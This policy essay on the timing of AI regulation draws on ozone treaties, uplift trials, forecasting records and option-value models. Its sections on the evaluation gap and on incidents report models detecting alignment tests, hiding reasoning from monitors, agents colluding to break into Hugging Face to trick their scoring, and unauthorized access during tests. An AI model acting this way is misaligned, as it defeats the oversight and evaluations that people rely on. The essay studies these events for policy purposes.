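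The two networks also want different things. OpenAI's president and investors fund Leading the Future. Its rival, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, so the industry is not united against regulation. Lobbying by AI's customers would be a more serious sign of entrenchment, because hospitals, banks and manufacturers have far more employees and voters behind them than a few developers do.

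### Whether AI is easier to change than older technologies

There is a good case that the power problem is weaker for AI than for cars or power stations. Developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and retired its main versions from ChatGPT about six months later. By contrast, McEvoy's switch to lower-octane engines would have taken about thirteen years. Because many people use AI through a few companies' computers, one correction can reach hundreds of millions of them at once. The Pentagon's experience suggests large customers can switch too.

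One reason to think the problem is stronger for AI is how quickly people have adopted it. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and by July 2026 OpenAI had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). AI is also entering many sectors at once. Research Communities by Springer Nature's *AI is already here* (2026) argues that this combination of speed and breadth may give societies less chance to influence AI before practices become established. But adoption is still uneven. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries with low adoption may still have time to make choices that others have already made.

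Kolt and colleagues add that late action can fail even when officials have good evidence. They compare the problem to closing borders in a pandemic, which works much better before the disease has spread. If a fault in a popular automated trading tool has already set off losses across a market, correcting the tool will not recover the money.

Rivalry between states also makes restraint harder, which was one objection to pausing the encryption research. Michael's fear of being stuck with a model that falls behind its competitors comes from the same pressure.

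Both cases are persuasive because they concern different kinds of change. Replacing one hosted model with a safer one that does the same job is fairly easy. It would be much harder to make a whole sector manage without AI, or to get rival countries to give up the same line of research. An official should first decide which of these changes might become necessary, because an estimate for one is of little use for the other.

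### How governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals

The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is the best-known counterexample to the claim that late control fails. Manufacturers came to rely on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), developed around 1930, for refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that initially required them to cut CFCs by half over 12 years. They have since strengthened it repeatedly, and every country has joined. The treaty covers nearly 100 chemicals, and countries have almost eliminated them.

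GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* explains why CFCs could still be controlled so late. Only a few companies produced them, and the largest, DuPont, made a quarter of the world's supply. A few industries bought most of them. The danger was also easy to explain, because one cause led to a hole in the ozone layer and a higher risk of skin cancer. Finally, substitutes were within reach.

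Jehn (2026) notes that Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all major producers, opposed regulation, and that the industry supported it only after finding substitutes. DuPont had identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But its work was unfinished, and MIT Technology Review reports that the company spent $500 million developing substitutes in the years after the treaty. Early research made the treaty plausible, and the treaty then gave companies a market for the results. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) describe how military organizations also helped develop and introduce alternatives.

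AI meets these conditions only in part. A few companies develop the most capable models, so an agreement among them could achieve a lot, as DuPont's change of mind did. Such an agreement would not work for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can supply them. AI also has far more uses than CFCs, and many of its suspected harms have several possible causes. For example, if fewer companies hire young programmers, AI or a weak economy may be responsible.

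Only some parts of AI have substitutes. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had newer models to offer, and a developer with a safer product may welcome a rule that forces customers to buy it. The only substitute for general-purpose AI as a whole is people doing the work themselves, if they still know how. Late control therefore has the best chance of working when it targets a particular model, feature or use, and when someone has already started developing an alternative.

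Even the success with ozone was incomplete. The treaty stopped new production but could not remove the CFCs already in the air, so the ozone layer may not recover until about 2066. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. Similarly, a late ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models could prevent new releases but would leave existing copies in circulation.

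### Signs that change is becoming more expensive

There is no reliable threshold beyond which AI becomes too hard to change. An official can still watch for signs that the opportunity for cheap change is closing:

- Large customers need more time to replace a supplier than the Pentagon did, or stop testing whether they could.
- Organizations no longer have enough staff who can do essential work without AI.
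- A developer postpones a safety correction because users or business customers object to it.
- Companies turn their announced data centers into buildings and long contracts that only growing AI revenue can pay for.
- Industries that use AI start to lobby against restrictions alongside the developers.
- AI systems become so closely connected to payments, electricity or water that nobody can switch one off without disrupting the others.
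- The best open-weight models approach an ability that officials may want to restrict. Once a model with that ability is public, the chance to prevent its spread has gone, even if everything else on the list still looks easy to change.

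## Estimating what waiting will teach

If AI will still be fairly easy to change in a year, an official who waits can still act then. But waiting is worthwhile only if it brings evidence that could change the decision, and brings it in time. Suppose a school system must decide within six months whether to adopt an AI tutor, and a good study of the tutor's effects would take eight. Waiting until the deadline would teach the school system very little. Even if it could wait eight months, the developer might have replaced the model behind the tutor by then, and the study would describe a product no longer on sale.

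### Four obstacles to better evidence

Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties of assessing and managing AI risks into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that only developers have, market failures, and institutions that are slow or poorly coordinated. The scientific gaps and missing information create the evidence dilemma. Market failures and institutional problems make it worse, and would still cause trouble if the evidence were complete. Waiting helps with some of these obstacles but does not remove any of them by itself.

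Waiting helps most with gaps in scientific knowledge. Researchers cannot yet reliably train a model to behave as its developer intends, explain why it gave a particular answer, or identify its dangerous capabilities before release. They may learn to do so if someone pays for the research and the models don't change faster than the methods improve. Some effects also take years to appear, regardless of research spending. Nobody can find out in 2026, for example, whether children who learn to write with AI will write worse as adults.

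Slow effects of this kind are the best argument for waiting, but only if someone starts measuring them immediately. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standard, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Without measurements, an official may wait through five more years of AI use and gain hardly any evidence.

Waiting does much less to reveal the information that developers hold, because that information comes out when someone decides to release it or to require its release. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, and they publish only some of this. Some of this secrecy legitimately protects trade secrets and security. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders can rarely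 repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Open-weight models allow more researchers to study capable systems directly, and laws in several jurisdictions now compel some disclosure.

Market failures don't go away with time either. Many of AI's harms fall on people who are neither its developers nor its customers, so companies have too little reason to prevent or even investigate them. A company that spends an extra three months on testing may lose business to a less careful rival. Courts may change these incentives as they gradually settle who is liable for which harms, but cases usually arise only after someone has been hurt.

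Governments can use a delay to hire experts and build their own knowledge, but AI keeps changing while they do this. For example, some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers a question, and these rules may not account for that improvement. What a government learns about regulating AI over three years may therefore be out of date by the end.

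### A trial of AI assistance in the laboratory

One risk that researchers have followed from question to answer is that AI might help untrained people make biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of this kind. They had little evidence then about what people could do with the models in practice. Leading models did very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practical judgment, which written tests don't measure.

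*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represent the skills a dangerous project would require. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

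Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

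Only nine people in total completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect and doesn't show that AI didn't help novices. It is still evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Participants with AI seem to have reached a similar view, since they found it less useful as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

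A trial of computer-based work had a different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If so, how worried policymakers should be depends on which part of the work holds dangerous people back, and neither trial measured that.

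The laboratory trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the results came out on February 18, 2026. Six months is quick for a trial of this size with a preregistered analysis and independent assessment. Even so, anyone who waited for the results learned about the leading models of the previous summer.

### What an old null result says about a new model

In November 2026, more than fourteen months after the trial ended, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a further analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They went through the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

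How long the original result stays useful depends on why the novices failed. If they had failed only because they lacked manual skill, a better model might not have changed much. But developers can correct bad advice, and they seem to have corrected some of it. Better advice doesn't prove that novices would now succeed, because they still have to carry it out. Testing that would take another trial, and by the time its results appeared, they would probably describe last year's models too.

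A positive result usually stays informative for longer than a null one. If an old model clearly helped novices, a policymaker can usually assume that a newer, more capable one will help them at least as much, unless its developer has added safeguards. If an old model gave no clear help, a newer one still might. The null result does put a rough limit on what people could do with AI in 2025, and it is a useful warning against relying on written tests. The trial also provides a method and a comparison group that the next team can reuse. A government could fund a permanent laboratory to repeat the trial with each generation of models, which would shorten the delay but not remove it.

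Developers have to decide on releases with weaker evidence than this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of how well Beam and a competitor, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan. The participants did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped, but it also reported that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, which is a good reason to doubt a firm conclusion in either direction. The company's laboratory trials, for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

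Companies may also hold some of the relevant evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public reply that the company has strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much AI helps people with biological work (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). To weigh that statement against the published null result, an official would need to know which models, tasks and participants Anthropic's trials involved.

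### How well forecasters have done

If experiments come too late, an official might turn to forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested some in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Among other things, they estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. The superforecasters' estimates averaged 2.3 percent and the AI experts' averaged 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

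One surprise doesn't prove much, since events with an 8.6 percent chance do happen. But the participants also underestimated how well models would do by mid-2025 on other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters, who had better general forecasting records, were further off than the experts. Specialist knowledge seems to have helped, though not enough to make the experts' forecasts good.

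These were forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Forecasts of its effects on society have sometimes erred in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Bengio and colleagues, whose senior advisers include Hinton, report no effect of AI on overall employment so far, though there are signs of lower demand for entry-level workers in some occupations, such as writing. A hospital can't hand a job to a program just because the program does one part of it well, since rules, insurance, habits and the job's other tasks all get in the way.

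It would therefore be more reasonable for an official to expect new capabilities earlier than forecasters say, and to be much less sure how quickly they will change working life. Assuming that everything will happen sooner wouldn't correct for past mistakes. A capability that one person can misuse alone is different, because the misuse doesn't depend on an institution such as a hospital reorganizing first.

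It is too early to score most recent forecasts, but one from 2026 already has a partial result. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, set out how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) compared this forecast with AISI's latest tests and found that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening. Much like the experts in 2022, AISI had predicted the direction correctly but expected some of the changes to happen more slowly than they did.

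For the longer term, Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today. Officials can use them to check whether a proposed rule would make sense in only one scenario, but the range is too wide for them to work out which rule to write.

### The evaluation gap

Developers and governments get much of their evidence from pre-release tests, which take days or weeks and so avoid the delays of a large trial. The weakness of these tests is the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in them and how it behaves in real use.

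Tests can make a model look more useful than it is, as the written biology tests did, or safer than it is. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models further to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable versions. Across more than 300,000 real conversations in a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Some benchmarks also don't measure the skill they are supposed to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Testers also can't think of everything that hundreds of millions of users will try.

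In most fields, waiting would allow time to develop better tests, which could narrow the gap. With AI, tests may instead become less reliable over time, because models are getting better at recognizing them. If a model behaves well in a test it has recognized, the tester can't be sure it would behave the same way elsewhere. In March, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of an earlier model and warned that this problem may have weakened the company's test results.

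By December the problem looked worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a test of an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way in ordinary use, but the testers had hardly any cases in which they could observe this model without that suspicion.

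Testers can also learn from the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this reasoning too is becoming less complete. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes how the institute measured this with mathematics problems. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Testers learn less from written reasoning when the model can work out more without writing. Recent models could also leave particular content out of their reasoning more reliably when researchers told them to, but AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

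AISI still considers monitoring useful, and researchers may find tests that don't depend on whether models detect them or on what the models write down. Until they do, an official shouldn't assume that next year's tests will be more informative than this year's. Delay may make this kind of evidence less informative, even if no one is harmed in the meantime.

### What incidents reveal

Some of the most informative evidence of 2026 came from an unplanned event. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

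On August 26, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the public an outside account of the agents' behavior. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including their written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how their test was automatically scored so that they could trick the scoring.

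This would have been hard to learn from testing one agent at a time. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) points out that the agents pursued goals together that they could not have achieved individually. The incident also let investigators study the agents' motive, which they could not have learned from a list of damaged computers. They could see it only because the agents still wrote down much of their reasoning.

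The investigation was narrow, however. Greenblatt (2026) explains that METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether the company's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. The agreement therefore excluded the question that would interest a regulator most, which is whether the company could prevent a repeat. Nearly all the records came from July 7 to 13, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. METR took no payment, which removes one reason to doubt its work.

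There had been signs of trouble before the incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to the news site The Decoder, METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. After the break-in, METR urged companies to log such events systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

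Evidence can also exist for months before anyone finds it, and waiting alone may not reveal it. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to outside systems without permission during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January. The company's first search had missed it, and staff found the relevant records only in August, while preparing material that METR had requested. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

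Gathering evidence has its own dangers. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest tests of this kind, restricted internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of the work around the beginning of October. The pause was a sensible precaution, but while it lasted the British government learned less about the AI abilities that worried it most.

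Learning from incidents works well if the first ones are small and somebody notices them. The people who dealt with the Hugging Face break-in could repair systems and read the records afterwards. With a biological attack, the first clear incident might be the disaster that the evidence was supposed to help prevent. Officials who rely on incidents also learn mainly about failures that came to light, and this bias affects how much proof they can reasonably demand.

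### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

Between tests and incidents, outside experts can examine what a company already knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The company listed limitations of this argument, including that models might recognize tests more often, or have stronger hidden abilities, than it believed.

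Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

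Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

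A conclusion that a model is safe because it can't do much damage goes out of date quickly, since it may not hold for the model's successor. Anthropic had already let AISI test a newer model by early December. The review is still useful to an official because it explains what the low estimate depends on. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have been more reassured than METR was.

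METR had more access when it examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research so much that people could not keep it safe. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. After Anthropic shared extensive confidential data for the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. The second review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

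Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and described what was missing. It published everything it wanted to from the October review, in which it saw little, but had to ask the public to take much of the far larger body of evidence it saw in November on trust. Researchers at METR and Anthropic could see the confidential material, but were uncertain how to interpret much of it.

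## Comparing the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting

Once officials have estimated how much harder AI will become to change and what they would learn by waiting, they can start to compare the cost of an early rule with the cost of a delay. Economists have studied this kind of comparison since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about land and pollution, and several have recently applied it to AI.

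### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, brought the idea into environmental economics in 1974. They considered irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. If people will learn more during a delay, they can wait and develop the land only if the news is good, but they lose that choice once they develop it. An ordinary calculation, which weighs the average benefits of development against the average costs, leaves out the value of that choice.

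Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in its first period. In the second period, it is equally likely to earn another $60 million or to lose $40 million because the flooded valley turns out to have been valuable. Building now is worth $20 million on average. If the builder waits one period and learns nothing, the dam is worth $10 million on average, so building now is better. But if the builder learns by then which outcome to expect, it can build only if the dam would make money, and waiting is worth $30 million on average. The $20 million that learning adds to the value of waiting is called the option value.

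Environmental economists usually call this "quasi-option value", which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It therefore depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will always underestimate the case for waiting. They add that waiting may still be wrong. If the dam earned $25 million in its first period, building now would be worth $35 million, which is more than waiting would be worth.

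Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The value of a year's delay depends on whether the developer will learn anything in that time that could change its decision.

### When the rule is irreversible too

Rules can also be hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of coal-burning power companies that have to install scrubbers to clean their exhaust. The money they spend is a sunk cost, which they can't recover if the pollution proves less harmful than feared. This risk of wasted spending gives a government a reason to wait before regulating.

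The risk of irreversible damage is a reason to act early. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, and some damaged ecosystems never recover. Pindyck calls the benefit of preventing such damage a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores this effect, which makes it too unfavorable to early rules. It also ignores the fact that money spent complying with those rules can't be recovered, which makes it too favorable to them. An official therefore can't decide whether to act based on irreversibility alone.

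Pindyck's simplest model shows how large the first effect can be. The harm from pollution changes unpredictably from year to year, and a government can pay a fixed sum to end emissions permanently. Under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the government should act once the expected benefit covers the cost. In the model, it should wait until the harm exceeds that level, and the more unpredictable the harm is, the longer it should wait. For example, if the harm has no trend but typically moves by about 20 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent, the harm must be twice what the ordinary calculation requires before the government should act. The model's assumptions favor waiting, because the government can recover none of the cost and the damage rises only in proportion to the pollution, without suddenly becoming much worse at some point.

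### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict AI tutors in schools because they might leave children worse at reading and writing. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a similar example to explain irreversibility. Once secondary schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. The numbers below are invented, and costs are in billions of dollars.

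If the government acts now, the rule costs c, which includes the useful lessons that children miss. There is a probability p that the tutors would have done serious harm, in which case the government keeps the rule. Otherwise they are harmless, and the government repeals the rule and recovers a share r of its cost. The expected cost is:

Cost of acting = c[p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If the government waits and the tutors are harmless, it pays nothing. If they are harmful, children suffer harm h during the wait. Convincing evidence then arrives in time with probability q, and the government pays K to remove the tutors from schools that have come to rely on them. If the evidence does not arrive, the tutors stay and do further harm H. The expected cost is:

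Cost of waiting = p[h + qK + (1 − q)H]

Let p be 0.1, c 10, r 0, h 10, q 0.8, K 40 and H 200. The rule costs 10 whether or not the tutors are harmful. Waiting costs 0.1 × (10 + 32 + 40), or 8.2, so the government should wait. But the two choices cost the same when p is about 0.12, so an adviser who put the chance of serious harm at 15 percent would recommend the rule.

Changing one of the other numbers can also reverse the result:

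| Change to the example | Cost of acting | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.2 | Waiting |
| Repeal recovers half the cost of the rule (r = 0.5) | 5.5 | 8.2 | Acting |
| Late control costs twice as much (K = 80) | 10 | 11.4 | Acting |
| Evidence has an even chance of arriving in time (q = 0.5) | 10 | 13 | Acting |
| Evidence almost always arrives in time (q = 0.95) | 10 | 5.8 | Waiting |

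K measures the power problem, and q measures how well the government can overcome the information problem while it waits. The share r measures how correctable the rule is. In this example, acting now becomes cheaper if the government can recover only a little more than a fifth of the rule's cost. For the same result, late control would have to cost more than 62.5 instead of 40, or the chance of timely evidence would have to fall below about 69 percent.

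In this example, research that raises q from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the cost of waiting by 2.4, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for it. Research is worth even more when the initial evidence is poor. If q starts at 0.5, the government would act now at a cost of 10. Raising q to 0.95 would let it wait at a cost of 5.8, saving 4.2.

The formula for acting assumes that the rule works. If there is an even chance that it will do nothing, half the expected cost of waiting must be added to the cost of acting, which rises from 10 to 14.1. The dispute over cryptographic research is largely about this assumption. The companies see no immediate threat, which would make h small. But a foreign agency that stole the results would keep quiet about it, so q may be low too. A low q is a strong reason to act early, unless the companies are right that a pause would not stop adversaries,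 in which case the government would bear the cost of the rule and get little protection.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

Formal models of AI adoption apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to AI, which raises output faster. AI may also turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the industries already using it will be unable to switch back, and they will do more damage the more capable AI has become.

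People in this model learn about the risk simply by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, at a known average rate that does not depend on how many industries use AI. Each year without a disaster therefore makes people more confident that AI is safe. In the main example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if it is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Under these assumptions, the estimated chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

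An industry should switch to AI once its gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. The industries where AI could do the least damage switch first, and adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the industries using AI could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises the growth rate from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8 percent.

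When the potential damage from AI is large, faster growth in its capabilities is a reason for society to adopt it more slowly. The potential damage grows along with the capabilities, and most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little. If the damage in an industry would be smaller than its output from AI, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, unregulated companies would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, similarly conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to reduce AI's risks as much as it should. Acemoglu and Lensman would prefer to tax the use of AI in each industry according to the damage it could do to others. Since this takes detailed knowledge, they also suggest temporarily barring AI from the industries where it could do the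 most damage and leaving the rest free to use it.

### Gans's case for learning through use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different answer by assuming that people discover harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so people can't discover the harm in that period without some adoption.

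When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from it is a reason to adopt quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage worth 4 in each. If people could not learn, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If they can learn after the first period and stop, the limit rises to 40 percent, provided they value both periods equally. At a 30 percent chance of harm, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But it also has a 70 percent chance of finding AI safe and gaining 1 in the second, an expected gain of 0.7.

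If adoption is irreversible, whether to adopt AI now or wait depends on what people already believe about it. Someone who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt it more cautiously than they would if they could learn nothing more about its effects, because waiting for favorable evidence reduces the damage if AI turns out to be harmful. A pessimist who would otherwise avoid AI may want to allow some use in case the results are reassuring. If no likely result would change their mind, they should still avoid it.

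### Why the two models disagree

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", because it is as if researchers could discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. Environmental economists had much the same disagreement in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, in which information arrives whether or not people develop a piece of land, from dependent learning, in which they have to develop it to get the information. An oil company may have to drill to learn how much oil there is, but people usually learn about environmental damage through scientific research that doesn't require development.

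Even when people have to use a technology to learn about it, a little use may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the case for development depends on how much information each additional amount of development produces. In Gans's model, half as much adoption gives half the chance of discovering a harm. If a trial in a few schools would reveal most of what there is to know about AI tutors, the need to learn would justify only the trial. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that the chance to learn from early use could justify experiments in a few sectors.

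Neither assumption suits every harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Users' attachment to GPT-4o was similarly hard to assess, since its extent became clear only after many people had used the model and lost access to it. By contrast, researchers could study whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology by recruiting 153 people. It would be reckless to release a model in order to learn about the risk of biological weapons.

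Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that appear quickly, are mild at first and stop when use stops. It also depends on someone noticing those harms. The public learned very little from decades of driving on leaded gasoline, because the industry controlled the research. The same could happen with AI. *Robust Technology Regulation (2024)* points out that the laboratories best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

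### Newer models

In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. A regulator oversees a company that knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because the company captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up its technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives.

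The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. If a company that likes risk stays below the cap, it probably has a reason that the regulator would share, such as private evidence of danger or the prospect of better information soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, this policy gives the best worst-case result however the company learns and whatever its appetite for risk. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later. But the proof doesn't establish what the cap should be. To set it, the regulator still needs to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful, and to be able to measure and limit the technology's scale.

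The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what a delay would achieve if nobody knows how productive AI safety research is. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead of measurements. In the scenario, a leading company working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 percent.

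A regulator in this scenario commits to keeping the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delaying no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger enough would take at least 17 of the regulator's 30 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety research. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot meet both commitments under any policy.

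Better evidence reduces how much customers lose when the promises are kept. If a regulator could rule out only a productivity below 69 percent of the assumed level, it could require a year of safety research before development resumes, and most of the company's computing power for safety after that. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years. If the regulator could rule out anything below the assumed level, a plan of this kind could reduce that loss to as little as 4.1 percent. Raising q has the same effect in the school example, although the evidence there concerns the harm rather than the remedy.

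Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, attributes much greater harm to delay, during which about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure aging and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On that assumption, launching it immediately would be better for people alive today than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent.

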